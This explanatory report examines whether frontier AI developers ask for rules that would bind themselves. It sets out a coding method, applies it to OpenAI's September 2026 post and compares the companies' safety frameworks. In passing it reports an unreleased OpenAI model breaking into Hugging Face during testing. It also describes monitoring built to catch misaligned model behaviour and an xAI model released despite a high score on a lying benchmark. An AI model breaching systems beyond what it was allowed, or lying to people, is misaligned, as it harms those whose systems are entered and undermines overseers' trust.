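# How often frontier AI developers propose rules that would bind themselves

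## What it means for a company to ask for a rule that binds itself

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability then available. The group is small and includes OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, through its laboratory Google DeepMind; Meta; Microsoft; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded. Brookings estimated in *What is California's AI safety law?* that the safety law California enacted for such firms in 2025 would apply to about five to eight companies.

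These companies also help shape the rules for their own industry. They publish safety policies, answer governments' requests for comment, take sides on bills, draft legislative plans and pay lobbyists. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, compared nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes as they stood in June 2026. It found that the most demanding US state proposals had failed, while more modest ones, close to what the industry already did, had become law. This pattern is a good reason to look closely at what companies ask for, although it does not prove that they got it, since legislators may have had their own reasons for moderation.

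Many developers say they favor regulation, but fewer make clear whom it would constrain. A self-binding proposal is a request for an enforceable legal duty, ban or penalty that would apply to the developer's own models or conduct. This definition excludes promises that no authority can enforce and duties that would apply only to others.

### Where companies state what they want

Developers set out their policy in five kinds of document. The first is the frontier safety framework, in which a company publishes how it will test its models for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, and what it will do when a model reaches set thresholds. A framework is a promise about the company's own conduct and takes effect without government action.

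Consultation responses are the letters that companies send when a government invites comment on planned policy. The White House invited comment in early 2025, before it published America's AI Action Plan that July. A single letter may include a request for a safety duty alongside requests about electricity supply or copyright.

A company can state its position on a bill in a letter to a governor, testimony before a committee or a blog post. That position is relatively easy to assess because the bill has a text. Some developers go further and draft legislation, or a detailed plan for it. Anthropic published a Frontier Model Transparency Framework in 2025 as a recommendation to legislators, and OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework in 2026. Even a detailed plan can leave a lot open. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticized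 OpenAI's blueprint because its most important requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, depend on methods that do not exist yet.

Lobbying filings are the quarterly reports that US law requires from those who lobby Congress or federal agencies. They disclose how much a company spent and which bills it discussed, but do not have to disclose which side it took.

Companies sometimes influence legislation without leaving a public document. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that frontier laboratories were already giving congressional staff feedback on a Senate safety bill whose text was not public. A company that supports regulation in public could ask for weaker or stronger terms in private, and outsiders would have no way to tell.

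### Promises, calls, endorsements and duties

News coverage often runs together four things that differ in who can hold the company to its word.

A voluntary commitment is a limit that a company publicly sets on itself and can change without anyone's permission. In May 2024, for example, 20 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul.

A general call for regulation urges governments to act without endorsing a specific proposal. In September 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asked Congress for "a bias toward meaningful action over policy perfection." He said that several serious proposals were circulating, but in Gold's account he did not back any one of them.

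A company that supports a specific bill ties itself to that bill's wording. Anthropic, for example, endorsed the final version of California's SB 53 in 2025.

A duty is enforceable only once a legislature has acted and some authority can punish a breach. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework, and California's attorney general may seek up to $1 million for each violation.

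The same practice can move through all four stages. Publishing a safety framework began as a voluntary practice, then became a common promise, a proposal that some companies supported and, in California, a legal requirement. At each stage the company loses some of its freedom to change its mind, even if the framework stays the same.

### Sorting requests by whom they would constrain

Most of what developers ask for is not self-binding on its face, and it helps to have names for the rest:

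- An other-binding proposal is a request for a legal duty that would fall only on others, such as foreign rivals, auditors, chip exporters or the gene-synthesis firms that make DNA to order.
- A constraint-removing proposal is a request to repeal, block, weaken or override a rule that applies, or would apply, to the author.
- A non-constraining proposal imposes no duty on any company. Requests for research funding, faster permits and government purchasing belong here.

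Two features of legislation often determine how a request should be classified. One is the coverage threshold, the level of training compute, revenue, spending or capability above which a rule applies to a developer. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. The European Union's threshold is a tenth of that, 10²⁵, and its regulators can also designate smaller models.

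Thresholds can turn a request that sounds self-binding into one that binds only rivals. For example, Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of developer in the FRONTIER Act, a US House bill of which she is one of two lead sponsors. Every company that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations is a frontier developer. A "large" one also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the preceding 36 months. For a "very large" one, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. A developer with $3 billion in revenue over that period and $8 billion in AI spending could campaign for stricter duties on very large developers alone, which would bind its bigger competitors but not itself, at least until it grew. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would also allow a new Commerce Department official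 to raise the thresholds by regulation, but it does not give the official power to lower them.

The other feature is preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. Preemption can remove state rules without replacing them. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate removed it from a budget package by 99 votes to 1, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Preemption can also replace state rules with federal duties. The FRONTIER Act would create such duties and bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. A company that endorses the whole bill is asking Congress both to bind it and to stop states from adding obligations in those areas.

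### The laws and bills

Developers repeatedly mention eight measures when they discuss regulation. Four of them come from US states, which acted first while Congress failed to agree on a law.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Whom it covers | What it requires | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 | Developers, compute providers and auditors | Safety protocols and the ability to shut a model down fully | CSIS |
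| EU AI Act | In force since August 1, 2024; duties phase in | For frontier AI, providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Risk assessment and mitigation, security, incident reports | CSIS, Brookings |
| EU Code of Practice | Final since July 2025; signing is voluntary | Model providers that sign it | A detailed way to meet the Act's duties, including a safety framework | CSIS |
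| California SB 53 | Law; signed September 29, 2025 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties on those above $500 million in annual revenue | Published framework, transparency reports, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Brookings |
| New York RAISE Act | Law; signed December 2025 | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | Published framework, incident reports within 72 hours | CSIS, Future of Privacy Forum |
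| Illinois SB 315 | Passed in 2026; on a sponsor's list of state statutes by July | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | Similar duties, plus independent audits | Future of Privacy Forum, Rep. Lori Trahan |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft of June 2026; its frontier core became the FRONTIER Act | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $50 million in revenue | Framework, incident reports, reviews by licensed auditors; three-year preemption | Future of Privacy Forum |
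| FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 23, 2026; not enacted | Three tiers, by compute, revenue and AI spending | Transparency and incident reports for all; audits and outside assessment for higher tiers; preemption | Rep. Lori Trahan |

The state measures share core provisions but differ on whether they require independent evaluation, meaning assessment by a body outside the company. CSIS traced the requirement's history. New York's bill originally included it, but legislators removed it from the signed text after fierce opposition. California's SB 53 was amended to include it in July 2025, but the final version only requires developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. Illinois kept independent evaluation mandatory. None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains SB 1047's shutdown requirement.

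Congress has enacted neither of the federal measures. When the Great American AI Act draft was released in June, a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Seven weeks later, the draft's sponsors, Trahan and Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte said would focus oversight "on the largest developers and most advanced models". The bill went to two House committees and was still pending in early September, according to the bill-tracking site LegiScan (*US HB9925*). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Senate talks on a bipartisan safety bill had stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold,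 *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, but not yet the full text (statement carried by Targeted News Service).

The state laws stand until a federal law passes, but they face federal opposition. President Trump's December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states whose AI laws his administration considers onerous.

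### What a call for regulation costs its author

A company takes on no duty by calling for regulation in general terms. It can still oppose every bill that follows, each for its own defects, without contradicting itself. OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, and the United States still has no such license. The White House's June 2026 executive order on AI security set up only a voluntary arrangement, under which companies can give the government access to models before release.

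None of this shows that OpenAI was insincere. A developer might want rules and still think elected legislators should design them, and a public call for rules can help a bill's sponsors find votes. But the call alone is weak evidence that the company would accept any particular limit.

Naming a specific bill is better evidence, but how much better depends on the added constraint, meaning whatever the rule would require of the company beyond what it already does or is legally bound to do. SB 53's added constraint looks modest. Brookings judged that much of the law codifies practices that major companies already claimed to follow, and Anthropic noted the overlap with its own practices when it endorsed the bill. The endorsement probably committed Anthropic to little new work, but it still had some value, because once a voluntary practice becomes a legal requirement, a company risks a penalty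 if it drops the practice when a rival pulls ahead. The law also applies to competitors that had promised less, so a careful developer has a commercial reason to support it as well as a public-spirited one, and we can't tell from an endorsement which reason mattered more.

Some provisions of a single bill can constrain developers much more than others. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework would describe the developer's own risk thresholds, so the company would keep much of the control over its limits, subject to minimum requirements that the Commerce Department would still have to write. For very large developers, a licensed outside organization would also judge whether safeguards are adequate, based on whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend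 the development, deployment or internal use of any frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and defying the order would carry fines of up to $10 million per violation per day. A company that says it supports federal oversight could therefore be asking for something as limited as the publishing duty or as strong as the suspension power.

A federal rule that preempts state laws can even leave a developer less constrained than before. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. The Great American AI Act draft set a national limit of 15 days, or 24 hours if there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the draft's preemption clause would probably have displaced all three state laws for three years. A developer that supported the draft would have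 been asking for a binding federal reporting duty, but one that for most incidents allowed twelve more days than New York and Illinois do.

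## How to code a policy document by whom it constrains

To compare companies, we read each policy document closely, divide it into separate requests, and ask the same questions about each request. Without a fixed method, a reader who is strict with one company's letter and generous with another's will find a difference that does not exist.

### The coding steps

A request is anything the author wants a government to do or to refrain from doing. The coder works through six steps:

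1. Divide the document into requests. An endorsement of a bill counts as one request. So does a general call for regulation, even if the author lists topics it should cover. A topic becomes a separate request only when the author describes what the rule would require. A request that appears twice counts once. Promises about the company's own conduct go on a separate list of voluntary commitments and stay out of the count.
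2. Ask whether the request would create a legal duty, ban or penalty. A request that would not is constraint-removing if it would lift or weaken a rule on the author, and otherwise non-constraining.
3. If there would be a duty, identify who would bear it, using the bill's text or an official analysis where one exists.
4. Check whether the author is above the coverage threshold. If the duty would reach only others, the request is other-binding.
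5. If the duty would reach the author, check whether an authority could punish a breach. If so, the request is self-binding. If compliance would be optional, it is non-constraining.
6. For each self-binding request, estimate the added constraint.

A proposed duty on the whole industry counts as self-binding, since the developer proposing it is part of the industry. Endorsing a bill such as the FRONTIER Act, which would bind developers and also preempt state rules, counts as two requests, one self-binding and one constraint-removing.

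Vague requests are the hardest to code. A company may ask for "mandatory" rules without naming a bill or a penalty. The coder can take "mandatory" at face value but should mark the code as provisional.

### Turning codes into a share

The basic measure is the share of requests that are self-binding:

self-binding share = self-binding requests ÷ all requests

Suppose a developer sends a government a letter with 20 requests. Four would bind the developer, three would bind only other companies, three would remove rules that apply to the developer, and ten concern matters such as research funding and faster permits. The self-binding share is 4 ÷ 20, or 20%.

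If the coder leaves out the ten non-constraining requests, the share doubles to 40%. The coder can also weight each self-binding request by how much it would newly require of the company. A simple scale gives a request 0 if almost nothing it requires would be new, 0.5 if part of it would be and 1 if most of it would be. The weighted share is the sum of these weights divided by all 20 requests. If two of the four self-binding requests score 0, one scores 0.5 and one scores 1, the share falls from 20% to 7.5%.

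| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 4 ÷ 20 | 20% |
| Without non-constraining requests | 4 ÷ 10 | 40% |
| Weighted by added constraint | (0 + 0 + 0.5 + 1) ÷ 20 | 7.5% |

All three figures describe the same letter, so a percentage means little unless the coder also gives the counts behind it. The plain share shows how prominent self-binding requests are among all the company's requests, but it depends heavily on the occasion. If a government asks about energy and research funding, each answer on those topics lowers the share. The share that excludes non-constraining requests is fairer for comparing a consultation letter with a blog post.

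The weighted share comes closest to measuring how much the company is offering to give up, which is what most people want to know. It is also the least reliable figure, because outsiders often can't see what a company already does. The scale is crude too, since a new duty to send a notice and a government power to halt development could both score 1, although the second could burden a developer far more.

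### A worked example: OpenAI's post of September 9, 2026

In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) set out OpenAI's requests to Congress and endorsed four California bills. The post is a useful test of the coding rules because it mixes requests of every type with promises about OpenAI's own conduct. It contains 11 requests under the rules above. The codes and weights in the table are one reader's judgments, and another reader could reasonably change several of them.

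| Request | Who would bear the duty | Code | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory national safety requirements | The few laboratories with the most capable systems | Self-binding | 0.5 |
| A legal duty to monitor models for misaligned behavior | AI developers | Self-binding | 0.5 |
| A legal duty to notify organizations whose security a model gets around | AI developers | Self-binding | 1 |
| Wider adoption of the safeguards in existing state laws | Frontier developers | Self-binding | 0 |
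| SB 1119, on children's use of companion chatbots | Chatbot operators | Self-binding | 0.5 |
| SB 813, on independent assessment organizations | Organizations that want the state's designation | Other-binding | – |
| AB 1405, on AI auditors | Auditors | Other-binding | – |
| AB 1864, on gene synthesis | Gene-synthesis firms and equipment makers | Other-binding | – |
| No use of frontier safety policy to restrict open-weight models | Nobody | Constraint-removing | – |
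| No frontier duties for startups, small developers and researchers far from the frontier | Nobody | Non-constraining | – |
| Common government measures of AI progress and shared criteria for slowing or stopping | Nobody, as worded | Non-constraining | – |

Five of the 11 requests (45%) are self-binding. Without the two non-constraining requests, the share is five of nine (56%). The weights add up to 2.5, which gives a weighted share of 23% across all 11 requests.

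#### The national requirements and their limits

OpenAI mainly requests "mandatory, capability-based" federal regulation. For the details, Lehane referred to the company's June blueprint, which includes testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reporting. He wanted the duties to fall on "the handful of well-resourced laboratories developing the most capable systems," which clearly include OpenAI. The request is therefore self-binding, but only provisionally, because he named neither a bill nor a penalty. Its weight of 0.5 is mostly a placeholder until there is legislative text.

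The exemption for startups and small developers is harder to code. It would spare some companies a duty, but the constraint-removing code covers only rules that apply to the author, and OpenAI is not a small developer. The exemption therefore gets the non-constraining code. A coder could also treat it as part of the main request, since it only describes whom the national rules would cover. The post would then contain ten requests, and the self-binding share would be 50%.

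The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* argued that OpenAI's list would become a minimum standard that a large company could easily meet, while a smaller one would "have to build a department to reach" it. Exempting companies far from the frontier would answer much of this common objection. It would do less for a smaller rival close to the frontier, which might have to meet the same requirements with far less revenue.

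OpenAI's position on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, is the only request coded as constraint-removing. Lehane wrote that frontier safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name." OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, so limits on open releases could apply to it. The request is mild because Lehane did not ask to exempt open models at the frontier, and the request did not concern a specific rule. A coder who required a specific rule would code the request as non-constraining.

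#### The four California bills

News reports presented OpenAI's four endorsements together, as support for stronger AI safeguards. Only one of the bills puts its main duties on OpenAI.

That bill is SB 1119, which covers companion chatbots and which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 10. According to Lehane, it requires age checks, risk assessments, independent audits, parental controls and safeguards against harmful content. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that operators must also limit how long minors can use chatbots and alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Companies that fail to act could face legal liability, and Lecher named OpenAI as an example. OpenAI already offers some protections for teenagers, including break reminders, so part of the law would be familiar to it,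 but the audits and the liability justify a weight above zero.

SB 813 sets up a process for designating independent organizations that can assess AI risks. It is other-binding because these organizations must meet the state's criteria, but this code is open to dispute because an organization that does not want the designation can ignore the criteria. AB 1405 is more clearly other-binding. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the state must create a registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit." Both laws define the term as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law.

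Neither law appears to make developers commission an audit. In *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*, de Boer noted that they do not yet ban or audit any model. They could still affect OpenAI indirectly, because from 2029 it may have to choose a registered auditor for audits required by other state laws, such as SB 1119. The code records who bears the duty, so AB 1405 remains other-binding even though it may impose some cost on OpenAI.

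Newsom signed both audit bills on September 9, according to Xinhua, or September 8, according to The Next Web. OpenAI formally endorsed the bills only after the legislature had passed them, too late to have much influence on their wording. But the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because they would create a separate Californian system while national and international standards were still developing.

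AB 1864 shows why a coder should check the legislation. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* said the bill would "require AI models to follow federal screening standards." A coder relying on that sentence would code OpenAI's endorsement as self-binding. But the legislature's analysis, the Senate Committee on Health's *AB 1864* (2026), puts the duty on companies that supply synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids and on manufacturers of benchtop machines that make them. As the bill stood in May, those companies could not sell in California unless they followed a federal screening framework, and each violation could bring a civil penalty of up to $1,000. The governor approved the bill on September 30, according to the official text on GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026).

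An AI company has good reasons to support such a law. Screening DNA orders could stop an attacker whom a model's own safeguards had missed, whichever model the attacker used. The other-binding code means only that another industry would have to do the work, and is not a criticism.

#### Commitments and added constraint

The post also contains promises, which belong on the separate list. OpenAI said it would slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard, collaborate with other laboratories on voluntary standards, and develop a framework for reporting serious cases of misalignment, in which a model pursues an objective in ways that violate human intent or established limits.

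A company's own rules are easy to confuse with its requests to lawmakers. The Next Web included "mandatory alignment-evaluation gates before deployment" among OpenAI's requests to Congress. In Lehane's post, the mandatory gate is an internal check that OpenAI introduced for its Astra model before wider use within the company. Counting it as a request would have raised the self-binding share from 45% to 50%.

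The Next Web also argued that a well-resourced laboratory already does everything on OpenAI's list. If so, every weight for the national proposals should be zero. The argument is fairly convincing for monitoring, since Lehane wrote that OpenAI already monitors Astra's full record of actions and reasoning, although a legal duty to demonstrate that safeguards work would probably require something more. It is less convincing for the proposed notices, which would require developers to tell an organization promptly in writing if a model got around the organization's security controls without permission and accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or information. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI indicated in a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) that it had no written requirement to notify any external body. The duty would therefore be mostly new, and it would cover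 a type of incident that OpenAI had recently experienced.

The request for wider state adoption gets a weight of zero because OpenAI already faces the laws of California, New York and Illinois, and copies of them elsewhere would mostly repeat the same duties.

If the coder counts only the four bills in the post, which have a text and a known outcome, the self-binding share is one in four. Most of the post's self-binding requests are for rules that nobody had yet written down, or at least that OpenAI had not tied to a particular bill.

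### Whether two coders would agree

A result is more credible if a second person independently applies the same rules and assigns the same codes. The simplest measure is the percentage of requests on which the two agree, but this can be misleading when one category is rare. If only a few requests are self-binding, two careless coders who mark almost everything "not self-binding" will agree most of the time.

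Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two coders each judge whether 50 requests are self-binding, with these results:

| | Coder B: self-binding | Coder B: another code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: self-binding | 8 | 4 | 12 |
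| Coder A: another code | 4 | 34 | 38 |
| Total | 12 | 38 | 50 |

The two coders agree on 42 of the 50 cases, or 84%. Each chose "self-binding" 24% of the time and another code 76% of the time. Two people choosing at random at those rates would both pick "self-binding" in about 6% of cases (0.24 × 0.24) and both pick another code in about 58% (0.76 × 0.76), so they would agree by chance in about 64%. Kappa is then (0.84 − 0.64) ÷ (1 − 0.64), or about 0.56, which is only moderate agreement by a common rule of thumb.

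In a more extreme case, Coder B would never use the self-binding code. The two coders would still agree on 38 requests, or 76%, but kappa would be zero.

The same formula works with all four codes. In OpenAI's post, coders are likely to disagree about SB 813, open weights and the shared criteria for slowing or stopping AI development. The last of these could change the result most. Lehane asked governments to establish "shared safety bars" without saying that companies would have to obey them, so the request is non-constraining as worded. A coder who assumed that such criteria would eventually be binding would raise the self-binding share from 45% to 55%. Kappa measures how much coders agree, so it cannot be used to determine which of them is right.

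Coders can also disagree about how to divide the document into requests. Two coders who agree on every code can still calculate different shares if one counts incident reporting as a separate request and the other treats it as part of the national rules. They should compare their lists of requests before they compare codes.

### Why consistent coding by a language model can still be wrong

A language model can code hundreds of documents in minutes, much faster than a person can, and with very consistent results. Researchers still need to test separately whether the codes measure what they intended (validity), because consistency shows only that the model codes the same way each time.

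Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, ran such a test on closely related material. They collected 857 submissions to the European Commission's consultations on its planned AI law, from February 2020 to April 2021. For 348 of these, the same organization or person had also answered survey questions about AI. The survey used a 0-to-5 scale for concern about safety, concern about rights, and the importance of explainability (the ability to explain an AI system's decisions). The researchers had the language model Qwen3.5 score each submission on the same three subjects and scale, and repeated the process five times.

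The five runs gave almost identical scores. Their intraclass correlation, a statistic that suits numerical scores better than kappa does, was above 0.99 out of a possible 1. But the scores barely matched the same respondents' survey answers, with correlations of 0.03 for safety, 0.18 for rights and 0.10 for explainability, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The scores also did not separate the topics well. Those for concern about rights matched the survey answers on explainability almost as well as those on rights.

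Part of the explanation is that the questions differed. The researchers asked the model whether a text discussed safety risks, while survey respondents reported how concerned they were about them. A company can discuss a risk at length because the consultation included a question about it, or because its lawyers thought it important, without being especially worried.

The gap also depended on who was writing. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina put both sets of scores on a standardized scale and subtracted the survey score from the text score. The difference averaged +1.0 for the 38 business associations, meaning that they emphasized AI concerns much more in their public submissions than in their survey answers. It averaged −0.7 for the 15 public authorities. The researchers did not treat this as proof of strategy, since different writing conventions could produce the same pattern. They also did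 not treat the survey answers as the truth, because respondents may slant those too. They tested one model on one consultation, and another prompt might have worked better.

Still, the result is a strong reason not to measure a company's support for regulation by how much it writes about risk, since business groups' texts exceeded their survey answers more than any other respondents' did. A model asked whether each of OpenAI's endorsements "supports AI safety rules" could answer yes for all four California bills in every run, but a researcher who concluded that OpenAI was willing to accept limits would be wrong about three of them.

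Coding by who bears the duty is easier to check than coding by concern, because a bill usually specifies whom it covers, while neither a text nor a survey directly records a state of mind. A researcher can have people read the bills for a sample of requests and compare their codes with the model's in each category. The self-binding category needs the closest attention because such requests are rare, so a model can get many of them wrong and still be right about most requests overall. This check does not work for general calls for regulation, where there is no bill to consult.

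### The nearest existing scores

The best-developed system for scoring corporate lobbying comes from climate policy. InfluenceMap, a London think tank, divides a company's position into questions about particular policies, such as carbon taxes and energy efficiency standards. Its analysts look for evidence on each question in sources such as the company's website, its consultation responses and press reports. They score the evidence on a five-point scale from −2 for opposition to +2 for strong support, using climate science and government policy proposals as benchmarks. A weighted average gives the company a score out of 100. InfluenceMap also scores the company's trade associations and combines the results into a grade from A+ to F. A separate score shows how actively the company lobbies.

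Two features of InfluenceMap's method would carry over well to AI. Using several kinds of source makes it harder for a company to earn a good score with a single blog post, and including trade associations captures lobbying that a company leaves to others. The benchmark would be harder to adapt because there is no agreed AI equivalent of the Paris Agreement's temperature goals. InfluenceMap also measures support for climate policy regardless of whom it constrains, so a manufacturer could gain credit for supporting stricter rules on power stations as well as on itself.

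For AI, the closest equivalent is the "Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations" indicator in the *AI Safety Index*, in which outside experts grade leading developers. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that publishes the index, also campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI. The indicator covers public statements, consultation responses, testimony, help with drafting rules, and membership of trade associations that lobby on safety. It appears in the Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions. The later edition added Mistral, a French developer, but neither covers Microsoft.

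| Company | Record in the Winter 2025 edition | Added in Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Endorsed SB 53; moved from concern to cautious support on SB 1047; opposed federal preemption in 2025 | Endorsed Illinois SB 315; gave $20 million to a group that supports AI guardrails |
| OpenAI | Lobbied to weaken the EU AI Act; opposed SB 1047; supported preemption; no public stance on SB 53 | Endorsed SB 315; its president co-founded a political group that fights "burdensome regulation" |
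| Google DeepMind | Opposed SB 1047 and a "high-risk" label for general-purpose models in the EU; industry groups with ties to Google opposed SB 53 and the RAISE Act | A trade association that includes Google opposed SB 315 |
| Meta | Lobbied against strict EU duties and SB 1047; opposed the RAISE Act through industry groups; supported preemption | A trade association that includes Meta opposed SB 315 |
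| xAI | Elon Musk supported SB 1047; no public stance on the other measures | No public stance on SB 315 |
| DeepSeek | Helped draft a voluntary Chinese security standard for generative AI | Nothing new |
| Alibaba Cloud | Helped draft a binding Chinese standard for labeling AI-generated content | Nothing new |
| Z.ai | No entry | No entry |
| Mistral | Not in this edition | Its chief executive called EU regulation far from ideal but workable |

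Most entries record support for or opposition to particular measures, so a coder could convert many of them to the four codes used here. For example, Anthropic's and OpenAI's endorsements of SB 315 are self-binding, and OpenAI's support for preemption in 2025 is constraint-removing.

The indicator has no score of its own in the index. It is one of ten in the Information Sharing category, which also covers matters such as whether a company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models. Seven experts reviewed the evidence for 2026, though not all of them graded every category, and graders could weight each indicator as they thought right. Anthropic received a B+ in the category, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−, and Meta a D+. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and xAI received a D, and DeepSeek and Mistral a D−. Google DeepMind's grade matched OpenAI's even though the indicator lists no safety bill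 that Google supported. To learn which companies ask for binding rules, a reader would have to read the entries and ignore the grades.

A coder should record the position a company took while legislators were still deciding on a bill, because a company risks much less by supporting a law that has already passed than by supporting a bill that might fail. Both editions, for example, list OpenAI as having no public stance on SB 53 and cite its 2025 letter urging California to harmonize its rules with federal and global ones. In September 2026, a year after the bill became law, Lehane included SB 53 among the measures OpenAI "has supported."

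## What companies' own safety frameworks commit them to

Many of the promises that the coding rules list separately as voluntary commitments appear in frontier safety frameworks. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The frameworks are still relevant to whether developers ask to be bound, because California's SB 53 and similar laws require large developers to follow the frameworks they write. A promise in a framework can therefore become a legal duty, though regulators can enforce little if it is vague.

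### From threshold to decision

A framework consists mostly of conditional promises. If tests show that a model has reached the threshold for a dangerous capability, the company must put certain safeguards in place before going further, or stop if it can't.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model is "High" if it significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and "Critical" if it could create a new kind of threat. OpenAI promised to have safeguards ready before it deploys a High model, and while it is still developing a Critical one. OpenAI applied the framework to Astra, a model it had not yet released, in August and September 2026.

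On August 7, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra was Critical for cybersecurity. By September 1, after more tests, it was no longer in doubt. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* described a model that, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

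OpenAI tightened its safeguards between those two dates. It set out the measures in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring checks every token (the small units of text a model processes) and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. It adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed. OpenAI also paused about two weeks of training and put its largest training run on hold.

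In this case a company acted on its framework at real expense. But the method works only if the company has a fair idea of what a model can do. During testing, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was not running its monitoring on that model because it had underestimated the model, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

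Companies also need a procedure for revising their frameworks. Constantin reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework, most of which dated from December 2023, because it no longer suited the systems OpenAI was building. A company that reaches a threshold may well find that it set the threshold badly, but it may also find the threshold inconvenient, and outsiders will struggle to tell which reason led to a revision.

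### Firm wording, hedged wording and who interprets it

The table compares Anthropic's current text with the wording of the other four companies that *Common Elements* quoted in December 2025.

| Company | Version | Wording | When the company would hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.4, July 2026 | Firm on publishing reports; safety goals are "not hard commitments" | Promises delay in two scenarios, both of which depend on competitors |
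| OpenAI | 2, April 2025 | Firm: "We do not deploy" High models until their risks are "sufficiently minimized" | Before deployment at High; during development at Critical |
| Google DeepMind | 3.0 | Thresholds mark where a model "may pose heightened risk" without safeguards | Has conditions for halting both deployment and development |
| Meta | In force in December 2025 | Firm: "we will stop development" | When a risk is critical and Meta cannot mitigate it |
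| xAI | In force in December 2025 | Numerical thresholds, but ones that xAI "may utilize" | Has conditions for halting deployment, but none for halting development |

Meta's sentence has the strictest wording, but it leaves Meta to judge whether a risk is critical and whether it can be mitigated. OpenAI's promise depends heavily on the word "sufficiently." *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, objected that the sections on safeguards generally gave no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment."

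Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to proceed. They need explicit approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, if they rely heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose.

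None of the frameworks in these disputes had an outside party to decide whether the company had complied. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher described several cases collected by the Midas Project, which tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated High for cybersecurity. Gallagher argued that the rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards were meant only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test.

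The same month, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. Google had promised to run new risk evaluations for any update with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance." The updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first told the Midas Project that its evaluations of the older model still applied, and later added that it had run further ones.

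xAI's case is the easiest to check because its framework contained a number. In August 2025 the company set a limit on MASK, a benchmark of how often a model lies: it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time. By Gallagher's account, it released Grok Code Fast 1 a week later with a score of 71.9%. xAI's defense was that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher answered that loss of control is arguably a greater danger in a model that acts on its own, as coding models often do.

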